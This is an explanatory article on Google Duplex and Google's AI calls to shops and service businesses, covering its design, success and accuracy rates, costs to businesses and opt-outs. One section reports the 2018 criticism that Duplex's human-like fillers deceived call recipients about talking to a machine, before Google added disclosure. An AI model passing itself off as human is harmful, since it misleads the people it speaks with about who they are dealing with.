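People talk faster and less clearly to each other than to a machine, so speech recognition software gets more of their words wrong. Phone calls add background noise and poor sound, as Leviathan and Matias explained in *Google Duplex* (2018), the post that introduced the technology.

Even a perfect transcript can be confusing. In one example, someone giving a business's opening hours starts with "Friday, Saturday, Sunday we...", then switches to saying that Friday and Saturday are 11 to 9 and Sunday is 1 to 9. Software that missed the correction could tell customers that the business opens at 11 on Sunday instead of 1.

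The same words can also mean different things. When someone is booking a table, "Ok for 4" could mean four o'clock or four people. An optician who says "fifty-two" might mean that some clip-ons cost $52 or that the lenses are 52 millimetres wide. The sentence that makes the meaning clear may have come much earlier in the call, and the software may have misheard it.

Silence is ambiguous too. Leviathan and Matias point out that a one-second pause means something different from a two-minute pause after "can you hold?" This matters in a store call because an optician may have to put the phone down to check the rack. If the software takes the silence for the end of the conversation, it will hang up before the optician comes back with the answer.

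The software also has to decide when to speak. Suppose it waits for 0.7 seconds of silence before it treats a speaker as finished. It will interrupt an optician who says "we have the brown ones" and stops for a second to think. But an optician who just says "yes" will have to wait at least 0.7 seconds for a response, and may say "hello?" before it comes. Changing the wait would reduce one problem but worsen the other, so the software needs to use what the person has said, and how they said it, to judge whether more is coming.

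### How the original Duplex worked

The 2018 version of Duplex handled each turn in the conversation with three main pieces of software:

1. A speech recognition system turned the incoming sound into text.
2. A recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes a sequence while keeping a memory of earlier parts, helped work out what the person meant and what to reply.
3. A speech synthesis system read the reply aloud.

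The network used the transcript along with features of the sound, the history of the conversation and details of the task, such as the service the customer wanted and the time of day. If Duplex had just asked for a table at seven and the restaurant replied "Ok for 4", the history would suggest that four was the number of people.

Google trained the network on anonymized phone conversations. It trained a separate model to understand each kind of task, but these models shared the same data. Leviathan and Matias write that one of their main insights was to restrict Duplex to narrow subjects that Google could explore thoroughly. Duplex could book restaurant tables and hair appointments and ask about holiday hours, but it couldn't hold a general conversation. TechRadar (2018) reported that if a restaurant employee asked about the weather, Duplex would politely steer the conversation back to the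 booking.

This restriction made the problem much easier. Almost all a restaurant needs for a booking is the date, time, party size and customer's name, and Duplex could learn many ways of asking about each. A shop that sells thousands of products gets a much wider range of questions, so the 2018 design would have been a poor fit for store calls.

Duplex created its voice by combining pieces of recorded speech with speech generated by neural networks. It added fillers such as "um" and "uh" when it had to join very different sounds or needed more processing time. Leviathan and Matias say that people in Google's user studies found conversations with these fillers more natural. But the fillers have to come at the right moments. Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* explains that "so" can signal that information is coming, while "umm" gives the listener a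 little longer to prepare for it.

Google also varied the speed of the replies. People expect an immediate response to "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster, less reliable models when it detected that it had to answer quickly. In extreme cases, it used a rough approximation instead of waiting for the neural network, usually with a more hesitant reply. This cut the delay to less than a tenth of a second. Google sometimes found it better to add a delay after a complex sentence, since an instant answer would have sounded odd.

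Google taught Duplex a new task in stages. According to TechRadar, human operators first made the calls and labelled them for the software to learn from. Duplex then made calls while operators guided it with buttons or took over the phone, and it often failed at this stage. Finally, it made calls on its own, but could signal an operator if it detected it was stuck.

In June 2018, reporters tried hard to make Duplex get stuck. TechRadar's writer, playing a restaurant employee, asked for the first initial of the customer's last name. Duplex replied "It's Hill", which didn't quite answer the question but was enough to complete the booking. Lauren Goode of Wired did get it stuck. In her account, which Gruber quotes on his blog Daring Fireball, she asked about allergies and offered a table at 7:45, and Duplex kept repeating "7:30". A person then took over the call and finished the booking. Goode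 assumed the new voice was also a machine and was stunned to learn that it wasn't.

### The demonstration and the decision to disclose

Google first demonstrated Duplex at its developer conference in May 2018, where Pichai played recordings of it calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The audience cheered, but the demonstration caused a dispute because the people who answered the phone apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) summed it up as "good tech; bad ethics". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" and accused Google of adding the "ummm" and "aaah" sounds to deceive people.

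Leviathan and Matias promised transparency in their post but wrote only that Google wanted to be "clear about the intent of the call", which doesn't require telling a receptionist that the caller is a machine. On 10 May, two days after the post, Google went further and said it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in". It seems Google hadn't decided on the details. Montgomery reports in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* that a spokesperson declined to say whether Google would disclose that it was using AI, that it was recording the call, or something else, and said the company still had to test how people reacted.

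In late June, Google demonstrated its disclosure wording to reporters at a hummus restaurant in Mountain View, California, where they took bookings from Duplex. In one version, the caller said, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) reports that when an Associated Press reporter objected to the recording, Duplex offered to call back on an unrecorded line, and within minutes a human operator phoned and completed the booking. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said the disclosure left him "deeply encouraged".

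Google kept the human-sounding voice. Scott Huffman, its vice president of engineering for Google Assistant, said people had hung up on an early, robotic-sounding prototype, and that the success rate rose with each step towards a more natural voice. He told the reporters that Google was not trying to trick people.

Gruber found this disingenuous. He thought the fillers work because they make the listener think the caller is human, and he asked why Google Assistant didn't use them when talking to its own users. But he wasn't sure the trick was wrong, because the restaurant would have received a call about the booking anyway, and Duplex took about as long as the customer would have.

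The disclosure removes much of the objection, since an "um" is unlikely to fool anyone who has just heard that the caller is automated. It works less well if the person who picks up is busy with a customer and misses the first sentence. Google said in 2020 that Duplex always disclosed that it was automated, and Google's agent did so in the plumbing call of January 2026.

### How many calls needed a person

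In June 2018, Google said that Duplex completed four out of five tasks without human help. An operator could join the other calls or phone the business back, so those tasks didn't necessarily fail. Gruber thought 80% was good for a demonstration but "untenable" for a product on Google's scale, which would need a huge number of operators on standby. He doubted that Google would ever offer it widely.

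The next year's figures showed that people were doing more of the work than the earlier 80% figure had indicated. The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) reported that, according to Google, people started about 25% of Duplex calls. A person stepped in on about 15% of the calls that the software started. The software therefore handled about 64% of all calls alone (0.75 × 0.85).

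The New York Times also tested Duplex for several days, calling more than a dozen restaurants. It got four bookings, three of them made by human callers. If each call had a one-in-four chance of being placed by a person, people would make three or more of four bookings only about 5% of the time. But two of the three were at the same restaurant, and Google said it might have lacked evidence that this restaurant took reservations. The test therefore doesn't show that Google's figures were wrong.

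One of the human callers had an Irish accent, and his call appeared on the waiter's caller ID as "Google Assistant". When asked whether he was a robot, the caller laughed and said no. The waiter said afterwards that he had sounded "perfectly human". Google's customers and the restaurants it phoned couldn't easily tell when a person was making the call instead of the software. A year earlier, people had complained about the software passing for a person.

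In October 2020, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported that 99% of calls were entirely automated. Google credited advances in speech recognition, speech synthesis and language models. The mix of calls had probably changed a great deal too. Google was by then using Duplex to phone businesses in bulk about opening hours and services such as takeout, and had made more than 3 million updates to listings since the pandemic began. Asking about opening hours is easier than negotiating a restaurant reservation, so the change in calls may also have raised the automated share.

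To see how the mix of calls could affect the total, suppose that 95 of every 100 calls only checked business details and the software completed all of them. If it also completed four of the five bookings without human help, the total would be 99%, with no improvement on bookings since 2018. These numbers are invented, and Google's software surely did improve, but we can't tell from the 99% by how much.

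Google also said in 2020 that Duplex had completed more than a million bookings, so Gruber's doubts about the product were too strong, although his arithmetic was sound. At the 2018 rate, a million bookings would have required human help about 200,000 times.

All these percentages measure how much human labour the calls needed. They don't measure accuracy, since an automated call can end with a wrong answer that nobody notices. When Google launched store calls in 2025, Srinivasan didn't say how many calls the software completed or mention human operators.

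### The Duplex that Google shut down

Google ended support for Duplex on the Web in December 2022, but it did not shut down the Duplex product that makes phone calls. Duplex on the Web filled in forms on websites for users of Google Assistant. It could book a rental car or buy cinema tickets, which might otherwise take up to 20 steps in a phone's browser.

The voice technology and Duplex on the Web shared the Duplex name, which caused some confusion. Search Engine Land's *Google shut down Duplex on the Web* says that the web product would phone a restaurant to book a table. It raises the question of whether local businesses would stop getting Google's calls and tentatively answers, "It seems not?" Android Police quotes Google as saying it would "fully focus" on the Duplex voice technology after closing the web version.

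In May 2023, Leviathan wrote on his personal site, in *Duplex* (2023), that the technology was still phoning businesses, now in 13 countries, and spoke English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Japanese. In India, it could also use Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Google had shown information from the calls in Search and Maps more than a trillion times. That figure counts each view of the information, so a single call about a supermarket's holiday hours may account for thousands.

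### What Gemini changed

Google has said less about the conversation in store calls than about what happens before and after it. The Gemini upgrade that Srinivasan announced in November 2025 covers choosing shops, suggesting questions and summarizing the answers, none of which requires Gemini to speak on the phone. Gemini may well do the talking too, but she doesn't say so.

Google Research's later post, *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* (20 November 2026), covers calls made through Tasks, a Gemini app feature that carries out errands. Leviathan and Matias wrote it with their colleague Janet Zhou, and they say Duplex has "worked behind the scenes across many Google products" since 2018.

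According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), which summarizes the post, the main change is how Google prepares the software for a new kind of call. The first versions of Duplex learned from calls in one line of business and needed many new examples before they could handle another. By 2022, Google was using LaMDA, a language model that preceded Gemini, on live calls. LaMDA handled less predictable replies, while separate software still tracked the conversation's progress. Google can now give the software a written brief describing the task and any alternatives the customer would accept.

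This would suit store calls well. In 2018, Google would have needed to collect and label calls to opticians before Duplex could ask about sunglasses. With the newer system, Google could write a brief such as "Ask for polarized clip-ons. If the shop has only fit-overs, ask what they cost", and change the product for the next customer. Training separate models for toys, hair products and guitars would be very hard.

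Accounts differ on which models the new design uses. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*, writes that the whole calling system runs on Gemini 4 models, which handle understanding, planning and the conversation itself. GeekRadar reports that Google uses specialist audio and timing models alongside Gemini so that the agent knows when to let the other person speak. GeekRadar's account is more specific and seems more likely to be right, since judging whether someone who pauses has finished speaking or is still looking for the item is a different skill from writing a good reply. Faisal may have meant only the language part of the system.

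Neither article mentions store calls. Google would have good reasons to use the same system for them as for restaurant bookings, because the calls are similar and maintaining two systems would be expensive. But it could also keep an older version running for store calls, which need less negotiation.

The plumbing transcript doesn't settle the matter either. The agent coped well without the customer's details, but that isn't clear evidence of a modern language model's flexibility, because Duplex did something similar in 2019. When the New York Times used Duplex to call a restaurant, the manager asked whether there would be children in the party, and Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. Google could have prepared this kind of answer in advance, because any caller acting for someone else will often need it.

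### Two ways to build a voice agent

Companies now build voice agents in two main ways. Some use a chain of separate programs, as Google did in 2018. One program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Others use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound.

A chain is easier to inspect and repair. If an agent tells a shopper that clip-ons cost $15 when the optician said $50, an engineer can tell from the transcript whether the recognition software transcribed the price wrong or the language model changed it. The company can also replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The chain also produces text during the call, which the service can use for the written summary it has to send the shopper.

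A plain transcript leaves out how the person spoke. When the optician says "We should have one", they may be fairly confident or only guessing, and their tone of voice often shows which. A model that processes the audio directly can take tone into account. The original Duplex partly solved the problem by giving its neural network features of the audio as well as the transcript.

Delays can also add up when the steps run one after another. Suppose the software takes 0.5 seconds to decide that the optician has finished speaking, 0.2 to complete the transcript, 0.5 to begin a reply and 0.2 to begin speaking it. The optician waits 1.4 seconds, which is long enough to wonder if the line has gone dead. Engineers can shorten the wait by overlapping the steps, for example by transcribing each word as it arrives.

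A single audio model avoids passing text between programs, but it's harder to check. It may say something its developer didn't intend, and the developer still needs a transcript to find out. Developers can also combine the two designs, for example by letting an audio model talk while a separate program checks whether it has asked all the required questions.

Google offers audio models under the name Gemini Live. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) covered one in September 2026, and Google replaced it with Gemini 4 Live on 2 December. *グーグル、音声AIモデル「Gemini 4 Live」など発表 応答開始0.39秒・翻訳の待機時間は約半減* (ケータイ Watch, 2026) reports that the new model takes 0.39 seconds to start replying. That should be fast enough for most phone exchanges, though it is about four times the delay of Duplex's quickest, roughest replies in 2018.

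Claims about speed are hard to compare. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reports that response times fell more than threefold, which implies a previous delay of about 1.2 seconds or more. But *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reports response cycles of under half a second for the September model. The two figures probably measure different things, such as the time before the first sound and the time before a useful answer. A phone network adds further delay.

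McNeal lists Search among the places where Gemini 4 Live is available. People can also talk to Google Search themselves, so this doesn't mean that Gemini 4 Live makes the store calls.

Outside tests of these models give some idea of what voice agents can do. Blake reports that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, a version of the September model, scored 82.6 on the Speech to Speech Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra scored slightly lower, at 81.5. Both scores predate Gemini 4 Live.

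The index rates the models themselves, not Google's shop-calling service, so a score of 82.6 doesn't mean that 82.6% of store calls would succeed. A calling service also depends on its instructions, phone line quality and the rules for when to wait or hang up. A model with a lower score could do better on a call to an optician if its developer had set it up to stay silent while someone checks the rack.

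## How often do the calls produce a correct answer?

Nobody outside Google can say how often store calls produce a correct answer. Google gives no completion or accuracy rate in its launch post, its instructions for shoppers or its help page for businesses. It could probably calculate one, because it records the calls and monitors them "for quality assurance". On its help page for service-price calls, Google warns that "AI responses may include mistakes" but doesn't say how many. Google gave a completion rate for Duplex in 2018, but that rate didn't measure accuracy.

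The best public evidence is about calls asking businesses what a service costs. It suggests that one call gets a price a little less than 40% of the time, because many businesses don't pick up and many others won't quote over the phone.

### What Invoca measured

Invoca (2025), which sells software for tracking and analysing phone calls, studied the calls that Google made from July to November 2025 to ask businesses on Invoca's platform about service prices. The businesses included car repair shops, hair salons, dry cleaners, vets, pest control companies and plumbers. The study doesn't cover store calls, which Google only launched in mid-November.

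On average, businesses left 26% of Google's calls unanswered. Car repair and tyre businesses answered 79%, pest control businesses 75%, plumbers 66% and vets 65%. When a person or a business's own AI agent answered, Google got no price 48% of the time. Pest control businesses and plumbers were the least likely to give one. Most calls to them ended without a price, often because the business said it had to visit the home first.

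Invoca doesn't say how many calls it studied, but most of them took place in November. Monthly calls rose by 162% in October and by another 324% in November. If the businesses got 100 calls in September, they got 262 in October and about 1,110 in November. Symes (2025) reports in *Google’s AI Is Calling*, a longer account on Invoca's blog, that November made up 66% of the total. On the same scale, that leaves about 210 calls for July and August together.

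Invoca's marketing chief, Peter Isaacson, took the growth as a clear sign that more consumers were using the feature. He may be right, but Google decides who sees the button and for which trades, and a wider rollout would also produce growth. The calls were still less than 1% of all phone calls to eligible businesses.

Calls also grew unevenly across trades. In November, calls to plumbers rose by more than 650% and calls to vets by more than 1,700%, and these two trades had the lowest reported answer rates. The average answer rate could therefore have fallen that month even if every business answered its phone as reliably as before.

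Invoca sells tools that help businesses find and fix missed calls, so it has a commercial reason to describe them as a problem. Its sample consists of businesses that use call-tracking software, and its advice is aimed at companies with several locations. Independent plumbers, who can be in the middle of a job when the phone rings, may well miss a larger share of calls.

The 26% can be compared with newer data on calls to businesses in general. Invoca (2026) analysed more than 70 million calls across ten industries and found that 56% reached a person. The share was 71% for calls longer than 30 seconds, which excludes most misdials and quick hang-ups. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 study counted AI agents as answering and Google avoids calling late at night. Still, there is little sign that businesses ignore Google's calls more than other calls. The 2026 report has no separate figures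 for Google's calls, so the 2025 study remains the best source on them.

### The chance of getting a price

If businesses answer 74% of calls and give a price in 52% of those, the chance that one call produces a price is 0.74 × 0.52, or about 38%. (Symes gives the share of answered calls without a price as 49% instead of 48%, which barely changes the result.)

Google phones several businesses for each request, which raises the chance of getting at least one price. If each call has a chance p of success and the calls are independent, the chance of getting at least one price from n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is about 0.385, that is about 77% for three calls and 91% for five.

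These figures are probably too high, because businesses in the same trade tend to behave alike. If one plumber won't price a leak without seeing it, the next one probably won't either. Suppose that half of all requests are for simple jobs, where each call has a 70% chance of getting a price, and half are for jobs that need an inspection, where the chance is 7%. The average is still about 38%, but extra calls help much less:

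| Businesses called | Chance of at least one price if calls are independent | Chance with two kinds of job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 77% | 58% |
| 5 | 91% | 65% |

The 70% and 7% are invented, but a trial in December 2025 suggests a similar pattern. Torro Media's *Google’s “Have AI Check Prices” Feature Is Changing Local SEO* describes how a marketing agency asked Google to check plumbers' prices in Wilmington, Massachusetts. After nine questions and a 22-minute wait, the agency got an email covering five plumbers Google had reached and several it hadn't. All five gave rough availability, but none gave a price.

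If each of the five plumbers had an independent 52% chance of giving a price, none would give one only about 2.5% of the time. If 80% of plumbers refuse to quote by phone, that would happen about a third of the time. One trial can't establish the true rate, but an 80% refusal rate fits better with Invoca's finding that most calls to plumbers ended without a price.

Invoca counts only prices, so a call that produces only an appointment time counts as a failure. Someone with a burst pipe may still find an email with appointment times useful, since it shows who can come today. Invoca also doesn't say how it treats a partial answer, such as the $69 diagnostic fee in the plumbing call that Fisher published.

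### Are stock questions easier?

Businesses most often refuse to quote a price because they need to inspect the customer's home first. An optician can say whether it has clip-on sunglasses and read the price off the tag without a visit, so more of the calls that shops pick up should produce an answer. If shops also picked up 74% of the time and gave a clear yes or no on 85% of those calls, about 63% of store calls would succeed. The 85% is a guess, and the rate could easily be much lower at a toy shop in the week before Christmas, because someone has to leave the till to look.

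A truthful "no" also counts as a successful answer. If five shops correctly say they have sold out of a toy, the calls save the shopper five trips but don't find the toy. Shortages tend to affect many shops at once, so calling more of them may not help much with the products that are hardest to find.

Calls about stock could well have a higher completion rate than calls about service prices but a lower accuracy rate, because stock answers are easier to get but more likely to be wrong. A garage sets its own prices, so its quote for a standard oil change is correct almost by definition. A shop assistant who says an item is in stock may be relying on memory or on an inaccurate stock record.

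A "yes" is less reliable when the product is rare. Suppose Google phones 100 shops across many requests, and staff give the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not they have the item. If 30 shops have it, about 32 will say yes, and 89% of those will be right. If only five have it, nine or ten will say yes, and only half of those will be right. A shopper looking for something scarce therefore has more reason to phone and confirm a "yes" before driving far.

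### What reporters found when they tried it

Tom's Guide's *I couldn't find a Labubu toy anywhere* is the most enthusiastic account. The reporter, Amanda Caswell, wanted a Labubu, a vinyl figure that was very hard to find in shops, for her eight-year-old daughter. She used an earlier button, "Have AI check availability", under Google's listings for several indoor play spaces. One had Labubus and gave her the name of its supplier. Caswell then phoned the supplier herself and agreed to pay for shipping.

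Caswell's account is less clear than the headline, in which Google's AI "made the calls and found one fast". She writes that she "ended up calling the location to follow up", which suggests that she phoned the play space as well as the supplier. She doesn't report what was in Google's summary, and the toy hadn't arrived when she wrote. Google's tool seems to have given her a useful lead, which she followed up herself. The lead was still impressive, since few people would think of phoning a play space to buy a toy.

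TechRadar's trial is a better test of store calls because it used the "Let Google Call" option itself. But its reviewer, who was looking for an Oribe hair product, doesn't report how many shops answered or had it in stock.

Another writer, at Make Tech Easier, reports trying several toys in their area without seeing the calling option, although toys are one of Google's examples. A study of completed calls would not count this kind of failure.

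Search Engine Roundtable describes a user who got mixed results from "Ask for Me", the earlier test in Search Labs. He tried it for two or three kinds of service in July 2025. One request got a quick reply, but he was still waiting for some answers four or five days later, and Google told him it needed more time. Google has had over a year to improve since then, so this is weak evidence about the calls it makes now.

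None of these writers describes going to a shop to check whether Google's answer was right. Their accounts are also a poor sample for estimating a success rate, because reporters are more likely to publish interesting results than dull ones.

### How a call can fail or mislead

People have documented several kinds of failure in Google's calls, mostly service-price calls:

- **No answer.** This is the 26% in Invoca's study. Torro Media's email also listed several plumbers under "Businesses we couldn't reach".
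- **A phone tree.** TechIntelPro's *Google AI Drives 300% Spike in Pricing Request Calls, Invoca Report Reveals* (2025) reports that Google's agent doesn't choose menu options and waits silently for a person. This detail is missing from Invoca's press release and blog post, so it rests on thinner evidence than the percentages. Google's calls to map phone trees may have solved the problem since. If it hasn't, large chains will be harder to reach than small shops where the owner picks up.
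- **A demand for the customer's details.** Symes reports that many businesses train their AI agents to ask for a name and contact information before giving a price. Google's agent won't provide these, and the call ends without an answer. Fisher's plumbing call nearly failed this way.
- **A refusal to give a price.** This is common among plumbers and pest control businesses, and it isn't really a fault in Google's software.

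The shopper can usually see that these calls have failed, because the business is missing from the results or has no price beside its name. Other failures look like success. None of the trials documents a case of the following, but all of them could happen:

- **The wrong version of a product.** TechRadar's reviewer calls his Oribe product a serum, a gift set and a hair oil at different points in his article. A shop might have the serum on its own but not the gift set, and an assistant who hears only "Oribe Gold Lust" could truthfully say yes.
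- **A careless answer.** An assistant with a queue at the till may say "I think so" without looking, or say no to end the call.
- **A faulty summary.** If an optician says that the polarized clip-ons will arrive on Thursday, a summary that reads "in stock" would send the traveller there too early.
- **A sale before the shopper arrives.** With enough store calls this is bound to happen, though nobody has published how often.

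The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that these errors are rare. Invoca can detect an unanswered call or a missing price from its own data, but it would have to visit the business to learn that an answer was false. A shopper who finds an empty shelf may blame the shop, or assume the item has just sold, and never report the mistake to Google.

### How to measure accuracy

To measure accuracy properly, someone would have to compare the summary the shopper received, the recording of the call, and the shelf for the same request. If the summary didn't match the recording, the error would be Google's. If the recording didn't match the shelf, the error would usually be the shop's, as long as someone checked the shelf within a few minutes of the call, before another customer could buy the item.

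Separating these helps because the errors add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that 97% of summaries match the call, staff are right 92% of the time when they say an item is in stock, and 95% of those items are still there when the shopper arrives. If these rates are independent, the shopper finds the product about 85% of the time. Perfect summaries would raise that by less than three percentage points. Having Google's agent ask staff to check the shelf might help more.

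The checkers should also visit some of the shops that said no. Otherwise, they would miss any that had the product and lost a sale. They should note whether Google's database already listed the item as in stock at each shop, because a call is only worth making if it gives a better answer than the listing.

Google is in the best position to compare the call recordings with the summaries, since it has both. A business that records its own calls doesn't have the summaries, which go to the shoppers.

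A newspaper or consumer group could still measure how often the answers are right, which matters most to shoppers. It could request store calls for a range of products and send people to the shops straight away to check. If 90 of 100 shops that said yes had the item, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 70%.

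## What do the calls mean for the shops that receive them?

A store call takes a minute or two of an employee's time and gives the shop a chance to win a customer. Google doesn't charge shops for the calls or pay them for the answers. It tells businesses that sharing the information "can encourage customers to visit", and sometimes it will, but most shops that answer won't make a sale.

### What a call costs

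Suppose Google phones five opticians for the traveller who wants one pair of clip-on sunglasses, and each spends two minutes on the call. Together they spend ten minutes of staff time for at most one sale. If staff cost $20 an hour, the request costs each optician 67 cents, or $3.33 for all five.

An optician that makes $22.50 on a $45 pair of glasses breaks even on the calls if about 3% of them lead to a sale. A pharmacy that makes $2 on a tube of hand cream needs a sale from one call in three to break even. But if Google calls five pharmacies for one customer, they can average at most one sale per five calls.

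How much a call disrupts a shop also depends on when it comes. An employee may have time to check stock on a quiet Tuesday morning, but on the Saturday before Christmas, a customer may leave the queue while the cashier looks for a toy Google asked about, and the shop loses the sale.

Google often phones more than five businesses for a single request. Mike Blumenthal, a local search analyst, tried the "Ask for Me" test in early 2025. He reports in Search Engine Journal's *Google's New 'Ask For Me' Reviewed* that Google phoned eight businesses about an oil change and 11 about tyres. When he more recently used store calls to look for engagement rings, Google tried about 20 stores and one answered, according to Near Media's *Why Google Deletes 2% of Reviews, Siri Search, Google's New In-Stock Check* (2026). The process took 48 hours, far longer than the half hour that reviewers reported in November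 2025. If all 20 stores had spent two minutes on the phone, the request would have used 40 minutes of staff time.

Google took most of Blumenthal's results from Merchant Center, where retailers upload their stock data. A jeweller with an inventory feed can therefore reach the same shopper without answering a call, which is probably cheaper for any shop that can manage the uploads.

### Would the shopper have called anyway?

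Shops already got many calls about stock before Google's automated calls began. Chain Store Age's *Google helps small retailers handle large call volumes* describes Cliff's Variety, an independent shop in San Francisco that often got more than 50 calls a day, over 60% of them about products in stock. If each took two minutes, 30 such calls would take up an hour of staff time. Small businesses in Google's tests got far fewer calls, an average of 13 a day, according to Google's *Helping small business phones get smart with CallJoy*.

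Google's calls could make staff busier even if they replace calls from shoppers, because a shopper can stop at the first shop that has the item and Google may not. If each of five opticians has an even chance of stocking the clip-ons, a shopper phoning them in turn makes about two calls on average, while Google may phone all five. In Blumenthal's oil-change test, Google returned answers from three businesses, so it didn't stop at the first. Google hasn't said whether it stops early when the question is only about stock.

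Some requests come from people who would never have phoned. AutoSweet, a vendor to car dealers, says younger buyers avoid phone calls because they find them stressful. Such a shopper might have ordered the sunglasses online, so the calls give local opticians a chance at a sale they might otherwise have missed. If the shopper would have bought from one of the five anyway, the calls only affect which one makes the sale.

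### How Google limits the calls

Google says it limits calls "for the same info" and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. It doesn't publish the maximum number of calls or the exact hours.

Roth, in *Google’s ‘Ask for Me’ uses AI to call local businesses for you*, quotes a Google spokesperson, Craig Ewer, who said Google had call quotas for "Ask for Me" so that businesses didn't hear from it too often, and that the information collected "can be used to help with similar requests from other users". Google may well reuse information from store calls too, because otherwise it would have to leave a shop that had reached its limit out of the next shopper's results.

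Google could save shops time by reusing answers. If 12 people ask about the same toy during a ten-hour Saturday, separate two-minute calls would take 24 minutes. If Google reused each answer for two hours, the shop would get at most five calls, or ten minutes in total.

A limit on repeated questions helps a shop with thousands of products less, since those 12 people could each want something different. Ewer's quotas may also cap the total number of calls, but Google hasn't given a number.

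Whitwam reported that Google calls stores only during business hours, which still allows calls at the busiest time of day. Search Engine Journal reports that when Blumenthal made a request after closing time in 2025, Google emailed him that it would call once the businesses opened. If store calls work this way too, a shop may get calls for several evening requests soon after it opens, when staff are still setting up. Fisher, arguing for an AI answering service, tells businesses that "Google AI calls after hours", which doesn't fit well with either account.

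These limits will matter more as Google adds ways to request a call. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* that Google began offering calls through Ask Maps in November.

### Calls that Google makes for itself

Google also calls shops without a request from a shopper. It began asking about stock on these calls in 2020, when people couldn't find toilet paper or hand sanitizer. VentureBeat reported that Google was phoning grocery stores, discount stores and pharmacies, and experimenting with ways to show the answers in Search and Maps.

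A call to confirm details such as holiday hours can be a better use of an employee's time than a call to check stock, because Google can show the answer to everyone who looks up the shop. A minute on the phone may save several customers from calling with the same question.

A shop's answers may take up to five business days to appear, because Google reviews any changes to a Business Profile that result from these calls and marks them as "Pending" in the meantime. That delay is fine for next month's holiday hours, but a popular toy could sell out before the answer appears. Google doesn't say whether it handles stock answers faster.

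Google can also use what an employee says to write a post on the shop's profile. It emails the business about the post, which the owner can review or remove. Google offers this only to businesses that have verified their profile by showing that they run the business. Owners have good reason to read these emails, since a new employee's guess about a sale could be published.

Shops can most easily tell the two kinds of call apart by their opening words. In the plumbing call that Fisher published, the agent said it was calling for a customer. In Google's example of a call about opening hours, the agent says it is calling from Google Maps to update the hours. Google says a live supervisor monitors the company's own calls and texts.

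### How to opt out

The quickest way for a shop to stop the calls is to tell the agent during one. Google suggests saying "Please stop calling my business" or "Please remove my business from your list". Google doesn't mention any check on who is speaking, so an employee could opt the shop out without telling the owner.

The owner can also open the Business Profile, select "Business Profile settings" and then "Advanced settings", and use three switches under "Google automated calls and text messages". Google doesn't define each switch in detail, but their names match the activities it describes:

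| Switch | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|
| Bookings and inquiries from customers | Store calls, service-price calls, appointment bookings and questions about restaurant waiting times |
| Keep your profile up to date | Google's own checks of opening hours and popular stock |
| Post to your profile on your behalf | Posts that Google writes from the business's answers |

The first switch covers more than stock checks, so an optician who is tired of questions about sunglasses but likes getting eye-test appointments through Google apparently has to accept both or refuse both.

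Only verified businesses can use these settings, according to ReviewInc's *Contacted by Google About Your Business Listing?* (2026). A shop that has never claimed its profile can still opt out by phone, but it has to wait for Google to call.

A business opts out separately from calls that map its phone tree, by leaving a voicemail with its name and phone number on a Google number, +1-650-206-5555. To opt out of texts and WhatsApp messages, it replies STOP. Google says its human operators may still occasionally phone a business that has opted out to confirm its details.

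### How businesses have reacted

Groomers and vets were getting calls about service prices before shops got calls about stock, and they were often confused at first. Digital Empathy, a marketing firm that works with more than 600 veterinary practices, describes the usual response as "Wait, what is this, and why is Google calling us?" It says the calls disrupt receptionists who already have callers waiting. Beyond Indigo Pets' *Google’s New AI Pricing Feature* concedes that the robotic voice can sound like telemarketing, and AutoSweet says many people assume the call is spam and hang up.

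Even a welcome call can come at a bad time. The Daily Groomer's *What Pet Parents Really Want When They Call* says that questions about scheduling and prices interrupt groomers most, often when they're "elbow-deep in shampoo". The complaint is about calls in general, but a groomer still has to stop work to answer an automated one.

The Daily Groomer welcomes Google's calls and its choice of pet grooming as the main example. The newsletter's writer sells Teddy, an AI receptionist, so he has a commercial interest in automated calls. The newsletter reports about 50 calls a week across the salons that use Teddy, but it doesn't say how many salons that is, so each could be getting one call a week or one every few months. The writer does admit that it is hard to quote a price for a doodle (a poodle cross) whose last haircut was two years ago.

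Blumenthal is much more critical. He compares "Ask for Me" to a request for proposals, in which a customer with very little effort gets several garages to compete. The garages learn nothing about the customer, who learns only their prices and availability. He worries that this will push businesses to quote a low price on the phone and raise it when the customer arrives. A dishonest competitor could also use Google's calls to waste a rival's time.

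Digital Empathy's test shows why price comparison worries vets. Google's results listed a cat check-up at $170 from one clinic and $74 from another. A longer examination or a more experienced vet might justify the difference, but a pet owner may see only the prices. The firm suggests that receptionists also explain what makes their practice better, and offers a sample answer of more than 100 words. Google may cut most of that from its summary, but it seems more likely to keep a short detail, such as "we can see the cat today".

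Blumenthal's argument applies a little differently to shops. Comparing prices is easier for products than for services because a given pair of headphones is the same everywhere, so a shop that charges $10 more will look expensive. But a shopper who needs something today also cares who has it, so the only optician in town with polarized clip-ons doesn't have to be the cheapest.

Retailers' opinions of store calls are harder to find. Much of the commentary comes from consultants, including those in Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026). Liam Lytton, who runs a search agency in Vancouver, says that the software "is not charmed by a friendly receptionist" and records what the business quoted and how fast. The article also points out that a business that does badly in a summary usually can't find out why. Independent shops that compete on friendly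 service have the most to lose from these calls, because their friendliness can't win over a shopper until the shopper visits.

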